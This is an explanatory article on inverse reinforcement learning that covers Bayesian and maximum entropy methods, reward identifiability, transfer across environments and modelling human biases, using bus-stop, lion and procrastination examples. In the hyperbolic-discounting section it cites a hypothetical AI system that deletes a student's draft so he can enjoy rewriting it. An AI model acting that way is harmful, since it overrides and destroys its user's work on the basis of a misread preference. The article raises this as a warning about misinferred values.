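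In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) note that an unknown β of this kind scales all the rewards by the same factor without changing their order or the best policy. A helper that only has to bring this person dessert can therefore ignore it. But if two guests each pick pie 73 times in 100 and one slice is left, we cannot tell from their records which of them would mind missing it more.

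### Keeping many candidate rewards

Instead of picking one reward function, an observer can give each candidate a probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply Bayes' rule to the Boltzmann-rational model:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the person's actions, in order. The prior, P(R), is the probability the observer assigned to R before seeing those actions, and the Boltzmann rule gives the other factors.

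In the dessert example with β = 1, the gap in reward between pie and cake could be 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely at first. If the person picks pie in eight of the first ten choices, the probabilities of these gaps become 8, 49 and 43 per cent. If they pick pie in 73 of the first 100, the probability that the gap is 1 rises above 99.9 per cent.

In larger problems the prior matters much more. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near zero when most states are unimportant, and one that favours a few high rewards and many low ones when the person is heading for a goal. They also prove that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the most probable reward under a prior of the first kind. Choosing λ in the linear programme therefore amounts to choosing a prior.

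Ramachandran and Amir propose that a machine that must act while still unsure of the reward should find the best policy for the average reward. Suppose the bus company has cut its service, so that waiting is worth about −5.26, and the woman's penalty for walking is equally likely to be 3 or 6. The average penalty is 4.5, so the machine should tell her to walk, although there is an even chance that the penalty is 6 and she would do better to wait.

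Nobody can list every possible reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk among them. At each step it tries a small change to the current reward function and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions. It always accepts a more probable version and sometimes accepts a less probable one, so that it visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its probability. To calculate those probabilities, it has to keep track of the best policy as the reward function changes. In tests on simulated agents in environments with 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

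Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judged that Bayesian IRL was hard to scale and that researchers had shown it working only in fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a faster successor to PolicyWalk that searches over the values of actions and computes rewards from them, which takes much less computation than computing action values from rewards.

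### Maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) returned to matching the expert's feature counts. Many probability distributions over paths can match those counts, so they chose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the feature counts do not support.

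Let P(ζ) be the probability of a path ζ, f_ζ its feature counts and f̃ the average counts in the demonstrations. The task is to maximise the entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), while keeping Σ P(ζ)f_ζ = f̃ and making the probabilities add up to one. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, θ to the features and ν to the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

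−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f_ζ + ν = 0, and so P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f_ζ) over all paths. The multipliers θ act as reward weights, so θ · f_ζ is the reward of path ζ, and the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The exponential comes from the decision to maximise entropy, not from evidence about how people choose.

To find θ, a program starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to make the demonstrations more probable. Their average log probability is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ). As θ changes, θ · f̃ changes at the rate f̃, the observed feature counts, and log Z(θ) changes at the rate Σ P(ζ)f_ζ, the expected feature counts under the model. The gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights, is therefore the observed counts minus the expected ones.

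In the dessert example, the only feature is whether the choice is pie, and its observed average is 0.73. At θ = 0 the model's expected average is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.23 and the weight should rise. At θ = 2 the expected average is 0.88, so the weight should fall. At θ = 1 the expected average matches the observed 0.73, so the search stops, and the answer is the same as the one from the log odds with β = 1.

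Ziebart and colleagues tested this method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, across a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route matched an average of 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver drove, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. The predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest route.

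For comparison, the Boltzmann rule applied at each junction scored 77.3 per cent. This rule and the maximum entropy model can assign different probabilities even when all routes are equally good. Suppose a driver can take one direct road, or another road that later splits in two. The Boltzmann rule splits the probability evenly at each junction, giving the direct road 50 per cent and the other two routes 25 per cent each, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

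The 2008 formula is exact only when actions have certain results. When luck is involved, it can give a high probability to any path that turns out well, as though the woman could choose when the bus arrives. Gleave and Toyer show that a model of this kind takes undue risks, such as trying a dangerous shortcut because one of its possible outcomes is good. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the person's own actions, given what she knows when she takes each one. It leads to these equations:

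Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]
V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)
π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The last line is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, except that Q now includes a bonus for randomness in later choices. If the rewards in the bus stop example are attached to actions, with waiting worth −1, walking −3 and being at home 0, the equations predict that she will walk at 20 per cent of her decisions. An observer who sees her walk at only 5 per cent would raise the penalty for walking from 3 to 4.7, which lowers the prediction to 5 per cent.

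When the observer assumed that she always chose well, her behaviour showed only that the penalty was at least 1.82. The figure of 4.7 comes from the added assumption that people make large mistakes less often than small ones, at exactly the rate the formula gives. If she never walked, the estimate would rise without limit.

### Classification and a few regressions

Later researchers replaced the weighted features with neural networks, and Gleave and Toyer report that versions of maximum entropy IRL now work on simulated robots with continuous movement. But many of these methods have to compute a new best policy each time they adjust the reward, and others train two networks against each other, which is hard to tune. Van der Laan and colleagues found a method that avoids both problems.

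The logarithm of a person's own policy is a reward function that always fits their behaviour. For the woman at the stop, it gives log 0.95 = −0.05 for waiting and log 0.05 = −3.0 for walking. Put into the equations above, these rewards predict her behaviour perfectly. They also rank policies correctly under the present timetable, putting always waiting ahead of always walking by 2.9, the same margin as with rewards of −1 and −4.7. But they only restate what she does. If the chance of a bus falls to 0.1, they make waiting worth −0.27 and walking −3.0, so a helper using them would tell her to keep waiting. A helper using −1 and −4.7 would correctly tell her to walk.

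An observer needs a fact from outside the data to get from the first pair of rewards to the second. In the simplest case, this is the reward g(s) of one reference action a₀ in each state, such as −1 for waiting at the stop. The current version of the method, which van der Laan and colleagues call GenPQR, then has three steps.

1. Train a classifier, a program that predicts which action the person takes in each state, and take the logarithms of its probabilities.
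2. Estimate Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a₀)] by regression, the standard technique for predicting a number from data, repeating it a few times until the estimates settle.
3. Compute the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) + g(s).

The bus stop example is small enough to solve by hand. Q for waiting is 0.949/0.55, or 1.72, and Q for walking is −3.0 + 1 = −2.0. The reward for walking is then −2.0 − 1.72 − 1, or about −4.7. The gradual search gave the same figure.

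The method assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β, that the observer knows the discount factor, and that the reference reward is right. The data must also contain enough examples of every action that matters. Van der Laan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows as the rarest action becomes rarer. If a commuter hardly ever walks, the estimated reward for walking depends on the logarithm of a small probability, which is harder to estimate accurately than it would be for a commuter who often walks.

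They tested the method in a simulated world with five actions, using 1,000 demonstrations of ten steps each. They compared it mainly with DeepPQR, which Geng, Nassif and colleagues developed in *Deep PQR*. DeepPQR builds on a similar idea and also requires the reward for one action to be known, typically the action of doing nothing.

| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
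| GenPQR with a simple classifier | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR with DeepPQR's policy estimate | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GenPQR with a simple classifier and decision trees for the regression | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| Logarithm of the policy alone | 3.40 | 0.37 |

More than half of GenPQR's lead over DeepPQR came from the better classifier, and GenPQR fell behind when it used decision trees instead of a neural network. Its advantage was clearer with many actions. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 with either policy estimate. The simulated demonstrators chose by exactly the rule that the method assumes, with β = 1, so these results do not show how well it would work on people.

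In a further test with 20 actions, the researchers added a second dataset that recorded how well things turned out in each state but not what the demonstrator did there. In the bus stop example, this would be a survey of how content commuters are, with no record of who waited and who walked. With 5,000 such records, GenPQR's error fell from 0.44 to 0.21.

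## What stays ambiguous even when the person acts perfectly

Even if an observer knows exactly how a person's reward function turns into behaviour, knows the odds she faces and can watch her forever, several reward functions will still fit everything she does. Researchers call this partial identifiability, meaning that the data can narrow the reward function to a set of candidates but not to a single one. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, no method that uses only that behaviour can tell them apart.

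How much this ambiguity matters depends on how a helper will use the inferred reward function. Some candidate reward functions differ in ways that never affect a decision, but others fit everything the observer has seen equally well and would still lead the helper to act differently next.

### Three changes that behaviour can hide

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This doesn't change which actions are best, so an observer can't infer the scale from the behaviour of someone who always takes the best action. If she is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β, however, the observer can infer the scale from her mistakes.

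Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is less obvious. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose each move from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a potential to each state and γ is the discount factor. The person gains reward on entering a state and loses an amount of equal discounted value on leaving it. Over a long sequence the added terms are −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − …, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). That depends only on where she started, so it cannot affect what she should do. Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case, in which all states have the same potential.

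Next-state redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. The woman at the bus stop gets −1 for every five minutes of waiting, and the bus comes half the time. If she instead got 0 when it came and −2 when it didn't, the average would still be −1 and she would behave the same way. But the original reward describes someone who dislikes waiting, and the new one describes someone who dislikes being let down. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a result that never happens, because that result doesn't affect the average.

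Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. They also prove that, under either the Boltzmann-rational or the maximum causal entropy model, a person's behaviour determines her reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Any reward function that fits such a person therefore ranks every policy correctly in the environment where the observer watched her. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for maximum entropy models to continuous states and actions, such as the position and speed of a car.

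Someone who never makes a mistake reveals less about their preferences than someone who sometimes does. Suppose the woman in the game reserve could run from the lion, climb a tree or stand still, and she always runs. The observer learns that running is best, but not whether climbing is better than standing still, which a helper would need to know if she twisted her ankle. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour can leave the ranking of policies undetermined in every environment except those with a single state and two actions.

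### A woman, a lion and two rewards

We can divide the reserve into two states, near the lion and far from it. In each state the woman can stay where she is or move to the other, and moving always works. The discount factor is 0.9. Here are two reward functions she might have.

| What happens in one step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| She escapes (near to far) | 1 | 10 |
| She stays far away | 1 | 0 |
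| She goes back (far to near) | 0 | −10 |
| She stays near | 0 | 0 |

Reward A describes someone who wants to be far from lions, while reward B describes someone who wants to get away from them, hates going back and otherwise doesn't care where she is.

B is A with potential shaping, using Φ(far) = 10 and Φ(near) = 0. The reward for escaping becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 10, for staying far 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and for going back 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. The reward for staying near remains 0.

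Under A, escaping and then keeping away is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Under B, the woman gets the 10 at once and nothing afterwards. Staying near the lion for good is worth 0 under both, so she should flee. Once she is far away, keeping away is worth 10 under A, and going back and fleeing again is worth 9. Under B, keeping away is worth 0 and going back and fleeing again is worth −1. The difference is 1 under both, so even a Boltzmann-rational woman would make the same mistakes at the same rate under A as under B.

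The two rewards differ on where she should begin. Starting beside the lion is worth 10 under both, but starting far away is worth 10 under A and 0 under B. Her behaviour cannot reveal this difference if she never chooses where she starts. However, a helper that used B to plan her walk would have her begin next to the lion.

### What happens when the world changes

Now suppose escaping takes effort, which reduces her reward by 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, escaping is worth 5 under both rewards, so she should still escape.

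A and B lead to different choices if the discount factor falls to 0.5. A discount factor can represent the chance that a situation lasts another step, so 0.5 could describe a reserve where rangers have an even chance of removing the lion at each step. Under A, safety is now worth only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so escaping is worth 2 − 5 = −3 and she should stay. Under B, escaping is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and she should flee. B rewards her for all her later safety at once, when she escapes, and its 10 was the correct total for a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5 that safety is worth 2, but B still gives her 10.

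Redistribution causes the same trouble when the odds change. Take the reduced bus service again, with a 0.1 chance of a bus and a penalty of 6 for walking. If the woman dislikes standing about, waiting is worth −5.26, so she should wait. If she dislikes being let down, the average penalty for each wait is now 1.8, which makes waiting worth −9.47, so she should walk.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises whether the person is always optimal, Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model. In each case, guarantees about the inferred reward fail if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. A change in the discount factor is harmless only where actions don't affect what happens next. They measure how far two rewards disagree with a distance from 0 to 1 that ignores differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. At 0 the rewards rank all policies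 in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. For any observed behaviour and any change in the environment, however small, there are two rewards that fit the behaviour and whose distance is arbitrarily close to 1.

Two reward functions can favour the same action in one environment and disagree about it in another. Suppose an agent on a slippery grid tries to go right, and moves straight right, diagonally up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so both favour going right. If the floor dries and the agent always moves straight, the first function still rewards going right, but the second penalises it.

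A tiny change can do so much damage because nothing limits the size of the rewards that cancel out. Suppose the woman at the stop gets 999 when the bus comes and −1,001 when it does not. At a probability of 0.5 the average is still −1, but at 0.49 it is −21. The same thing happens in the lion example. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of −179 for escaping, 21 for each step spent far away and 200 for going back lead to exactly the same acts as A, but at 0.89 the woman should stay beside the lion.

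Nobody has wants like these, so an observer could reasonably rule them out. Skalse and Abate discuss such restrictions, for instance to simple reward functions. These restrictions may remove much of the ambiguity in practice, but they help less with the milder cases, because someone could easily dislike being let down by buses, or want to get away from a lion more than she wants to be far from one.

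### Watching the person in several environments

If a change of environment exposes the difference between two candidate rewards, an observer can try to watch the person before and after the change. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much the observer could learn by choosing the environments. They assume that the person always acts optimally and that her reward depends only on the state she arrives in. Even then, the observer can never determine the scale of her reward or whether a constant has been added to every state, and can never rule out that her reward is zero everywhere and she is acting arbitrarily. They regard scale and constants as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents.

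Experiments can remove all the other ambiguity. An observer who can set any transition probabilities needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments, as is typical of methods that halve the remaining range each time. Suppose the worst place for the woman to end up is beside the lion, with a reward of 0, and the best is at home, with a reward of 1. To find her reward for the visitor centre, an experimenter could let her choose between staying there permanently and a gamble with equal chances of sending her permanently home or permanently back to the lion. If she picks the visitor centre, its reward is above 0.5, and the next gamble can offer a 75 per cent chance of home. Ten choices would pin the reward down to within a thousandth.

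A psychologist can rearrange a mouse's maze like this, but nobody can rearrange a person's life. Amin and Singh show that an observer limited to a fixed list of environments can come reasonably close to the best possible plan by repeatedly picking the most informative one. Their assumption about rewards also removes some of the ambiguity. It excludes B from the start, because B gives different rewards for reaching safety and for remaining there. That assumption may be sensible for lions, but people value some changes for their own sake, as a climber values getting to the top.

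Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and assume the maximum causal entropy model. They show that an observer who knows the policy π can write down any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Setting v to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. In the lion example, there are four rewards and two independent observed probabilities, so two numbers remain free.

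Cao and colleagues then prove that if two people share a reward function but have different discount factors or live in sufficiently different environments, their behaviour together determines that function up to a constant.

The lion example meets their condition. Any reward that fits the woman's behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 differs from her true reward by 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. Any reward that fits at 0.5 differs by 0.5Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) for some potential Ψ. If one reward fits both times, the two differences must be equal. When she stays where she is, this gives −0.1Φ = −0.5Ψ, so Ψ is a fifth of Φ in each state. When she escapes, it gives

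0.9Φ(far) − Φ(near) = 0.1Φ(far) − 0.2Φ(near),

and therefore Φ(far) = Φ(near). The potential is the same in both states, so only a constant remains unknown.

A deadline can also help. Cao and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, behaviour over a fixed period determines the reward up to a constant, provided the reward does not change with time and the observer knows what the end is worth. Suppose the rangers will remove the lion at a known hour, the discount factor is 0.9 and fleeing subtracts 5 from the woman's reward. Under A, she should flee only if at least seven steps remain, because six steps of safety are worth only 4.7. Under B, she should flee however late it is.

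These results are hard to apply because it is difficult to find two people who want the same things but have different, known discount factors. Even observing such a pair would not show whether a commuter dislikes waiting or dislikes it when the bus doesn't come. As long as the bus comes half the time, each wait lowers her reward by 1 on average under either explanation, however patient she is. To tell them apart, the observer has to see her under a different timetable.

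Cao and colleagues also warn that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the measured behaviour can badly distort the answer. If the discount factors in the lion example were 0.9 and 0.89, the last equation would reduce to 0.09Φ(far) = 0.09Φ(near) instead of 0.8Φ(far) = 0.8Φ(near), and a measurement error would distort the answer roughly nine times as much.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this warning in geometric terms. In each environment, behaviour cannot reveal changes to the reward in certain directions, and adding a constant is undetectable in every environment. When a reward is learned from behaviour in two environments, its error in a new one depends on the angle between their other undetectable directions. The reward transfers well if the angle is wide but may transfer badly if it is narrow,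 even when the two environments pass a yes-or-no test of whether they differ.

An observer may not need to identify the reward completely for it to transfer to a new environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, can guarantee transfer even when some ambiguity remains. Which environments the observer sees can matter as much as how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first.

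### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations often take a lot of effort to collect, so it helps to know which environment to use next. In a robotics laboratory, changing the weight of an object is easy, but someone skilled has to operate the robot for each demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a two-phase method. The program first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the choice of environment. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that affect behaviour and are still uncertain.

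The loss from using the learned reward in the worst of the available environments provably falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate does not depend on how many environments there are to choose from. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

The method cannot identify anything about the reward that none of its environments reveals, so some error may remain in an entirely new environment however many demonstrations the program collects. Villin and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum entropy model with a known β. If the expert does worse than this model, the guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to the shortfall. These assumptions are workable for a robot arm, but nobody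 has a list of features that covers a person's wants in general.

### Choosing among the candidates that remain

Sometimes a helper must act on one set of demonstrations, with no prospect of more. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing methods by how they handle risk. Many pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, though it may be the wrong one. Others choose the policy that would lose least if the worst candidate reward were true, which can be too cautious and slow to compute. Bayesian methods minimise the average loss over the candidates, which requires a prior.

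Suppose A and B are the only candidates, the discount factor is 0.5 and the effort cost is 5. A helper that picked one candidate at random might have the woman flee or stay. A cautious helper would have her flee, because fleeing loses 3 if A is true and staying loses 5 if B is true. A helper that averaged the two candidates would also have her flee, since fleeing is worth (−3 + 5)/2 = 1. If A is true, both the cautious helper and the averaging one are wrong.

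The usual "neutral" prior, which Ramachandran and Amir suggested, gives every reward between −1 and 1 equal weight. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed anything. Suppose we draw a reward this way for each of the four combinations of state and action in the two-state reserve, with a discount factor of 0.9. Getting away from the lion and keeping away is the best policy in about 34 per cent of draws, while staying in whichever state she starts in is best in only 3 per cent.

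Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that give every policy an equal chance, then average the rewards, within a size limit, that fit the observed behaviour. They call this average the reward centroid and derive a formula for it, so a program can compute it without searching through the candidate rewards. The method removes an accidental bias towards some policies, but the average can still be wrong. A good observer would not treat all policies as equally likely, since most people avoid danger.

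Another approach is to prefer simple explanations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse. Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A, and if her rewards can change, she could also have changed her mind at any step. One of their methods works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period for as long as a constant reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds a reward function with the fewest possible changes. A second method looks for rewards that a small number of features can describe.

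In tests on small grids, these rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. Preferring rewards that change rarely makes sense for a delivery driver with one destination at a time, but it would be less reliable for a dinner guest, whose wish for pie may really come and go.

### When her picture of the world is unknown too

The results so far assume that the observer knows what the person believes about her environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) drop that assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They write about AI systems, but their argument applies to any agent that chooses what it expects to work best, according to its own model of causes and effects. They also assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, so only the agent's model is unknown.

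In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects the patients it has seen. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that make identical predictions for the original patients. The table shows the share of patients who do well.

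| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, if the first model is right | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, if the second model is right | 80% | 40% |

The AI always gave the original patients the best treatment it could, but the observer cannot tell from this which model it uses, so it might choose either treatment for the new patients. The observer can still infer that, for patients on the second drug, the AI must believe that the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. That range is narrower than −100 to +100, but it includes zero, so the observer cannot exclude either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can exclude one. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old data.

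The same difficulty arises with the woman at the bus stop. She may know from experience that the bus comes half the time, and may blame either traffic or a shortage of drivers. On a Sunday with empty roads, she should wait if she blames traffic and might as well walk if she thinks there are no drivers. An observer who knew her reward function exactly could not predict which she would do without also knowing which cause she blamed.

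## Building mistakes and false beliefs into the model

The Boltzmann rule allows only for random mistakes, and it makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. But many human mistakes follow a pattern. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

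Systematic errors don't average out over a long record as random ones do, so more data can make an observer more confident of something false. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that treats errors as random noise could predict this person's smoking very well, but an observer who used it might still be wrong about what the person values.

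### Inferring the bias together with the reward

To allow for a bias, the observer adds it to the behavioural model as another unknown. Let b stand for whatever shapes the person's decisions apart from her reward function, such as false beliefs or impatience. Bayes' rule then gives a probability to each combination of reward and bias:

P(R, b | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(b) × P(a₁ | s₁, R, b) × P(a₂ | s₂, R, b) × …

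To compute the later factors, a program works out what a person with that reward and that bias would do in each state.

Suppose the woman at the bus stop still waits after the cut in service. Her penalty for walking is equally likely to be 3 or 6, and she is equally likely to know about the cut or to be trusting the old timetable. Waiting is worth −5.26 if she knows about the cut, and she thinks it is worth −1.82 if she doesn't.

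| Penalty for walking | Timetable she believes | What she would do | Probability after she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Old | Wait | 1/3 |
| 3 | New | Walk | 0 |
| 6 | Old | Wait | 1/3 |
| 6 | New | Wait | 1/3 |

An observer who assumed she knew about the cut would be certain that her penalty was 6. One who allows for a false belief would put the probability at only two thirds. If this second observer then learns that she has read the new timetable, the probability rises to 1, and if she hasn't, it falls back to a half.

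Steinhardt and Evans's essay on IRL with a wrong model of the person lists everyday cases of the same problem. A man walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes he knew this concludes he wanted a walk. A woman takes a drug that doesn't work, perhaps because she thinks it does, because she picked up the wrong pill, or because she wants its side effects. Someone keeps forgetting his passwords, and the observer infers he likes resetting them.

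Forgetting is harder to model than a false belief, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, took a first step by simulating travellers whose memories faded at different rates. Their method recovered each traveller's memory limit from fewer than 100 steps. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, consider a different mistake, in which people give a robot feedback while holding false beliefs about how its world works. A robot that assumes those beliefs are correct may misread what the people want.

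### Hyperbolic discounting

With the discount factor γ used so far, each extra day of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies a reward that is d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures how impatient she is. The first day of delay therefore reduces the reward by a far larger proportion than the thirty-first.

If k = 1 and she can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow, the $110 is worth 110/2 = $55 to her today, so she takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 100/31 = $3.23 and 110/32 = $3.44, so she would rather wait the extra day for $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Someone who discounts by a constant γ never reverses her choice, because she compares 100 with 110γ however far off the payments are.

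Economists distinguish naive hyperbolic discounters, who expect to keep to today's plan, from sophisticated ones, who know they will be tempted to abandon it. A sophisticated discounter might plan around the temptation by taking a route home that avoids the bakery.

### A task left until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans apply this to procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows how much working lowers her utility and wants to infer R. If Alice were fully rational, she would work on the first day or never, because she gains nothing by waiting. But she does the task on the ninth day.

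A naive hyperbolic discounter could end up doing that. Suppose k = 1, R = 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after she works, and ignore the tiny cost of delay. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, and working the day after that is worth 0.29. So she decides to work tomorrow, and decides the same thing each day until the ninth, when her choice is between 0.25 and nothing, and she works. Any R between 2 and 3 would produce this record, so an observer who knew her k could tell that the task was worth at least twice its cost to her.

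Steinhardt and Evans did not assume that the observer knew this. They ran Bayesian inference on Alice's record with two behavioural models. In the first, she chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. In the second, she might instead be a hyperbolic discounter, with an unknown degree of discounting.

After Alice has waited six days, an observer with the first model is very confident that R is less than the cost of the work, in other words that she does not care about the task. A helper that acted on this might drop the paper from her list of things to do. An observer with the second model never becomes confident of this. When Alice does the work, the first observer's estimate of R jumps back to about where it was before day one. The first model can explain the whole record only if her choices are mostly noise, and noise is almost no evidence of what she wants.

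Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. Shah and colleagues point out that if an observer used hyperbolic discounting to explain the graduate student who misjudged his paper, it might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing. They imagine an AI system that deletes his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

### Waiting for a better day

Alice may not be a procrastinator. Steinhardt and Evans fixed the cost of working at 1 every day, but real costs vary, and she may have been waiting for a free afternoon. The economists Heidhues and Strack show how serious this problem is in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2021). They use a simpler model related to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of everything after today by one extra factor. A factor of 1 means no bias, and 0.8 means the future counts for 20 per cent less. They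 assume that the payoff from doing the task varies at random from day to day, and that the observer sees only when people do the task.

They prove that when people become steadily more likely to act as a deadline approaches, some pattern of daily payoffs can explain their behaviour for any amount of bias, including none. The result holds for both naive and sophisticated people, even if the observer knows the exact probability of acting on each day.

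One of their examples is a parking fine due within 30 days. They compare a person with no bias and one with a factor of 0.8, who face slightly different patterns of daily costs. The two people's chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both are just above 73 per cent on the last day.

In another example, the person has no bias and five days to act. The observer knows the mean and spread of the daily payoffs but has to guess the shape of their distribution. The estimated factor is about 0.82 if the observer guesses a normal distribution and about 0.57 if the observer guesses an extreme value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel curve behind the Boltzmann rule. Both guesses fit the data almost as well as the true distribution, so the observer has little chance of noticing the error.

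It would help to ask people what they would pay each day to keep the option of waiting. In the same example, 20 days of answers give a close estimate of the bias if the observer also knows the long-run discount factor, but five days of answers are nearly useless.

Both explanations imply that Alice wanted the task done, which is more than the first observer concluded. But she would need different help in each case. An earlier deadline might help a procrastinator, but someone who had been waiting for a free afternoon would only lose it.

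### Doughnuts and temptation

Evans and colleagues tested joint inference on people walking through a small town to find lunch. The town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives a reward on arrival and another one a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at close range even if lunch at the café is better overall. Their model of a person's plans is

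EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

Here U is the reward, EU is the total reward the person expects and d is how far ahead she is looking. The next action, a′, is what she expects to do then. A naive person predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as though she would still be judging from the present. A sophisticated person uses a delay of 0, because she knows that moment will be the present when she acts. Both choose each action by the Boltzmann rule.

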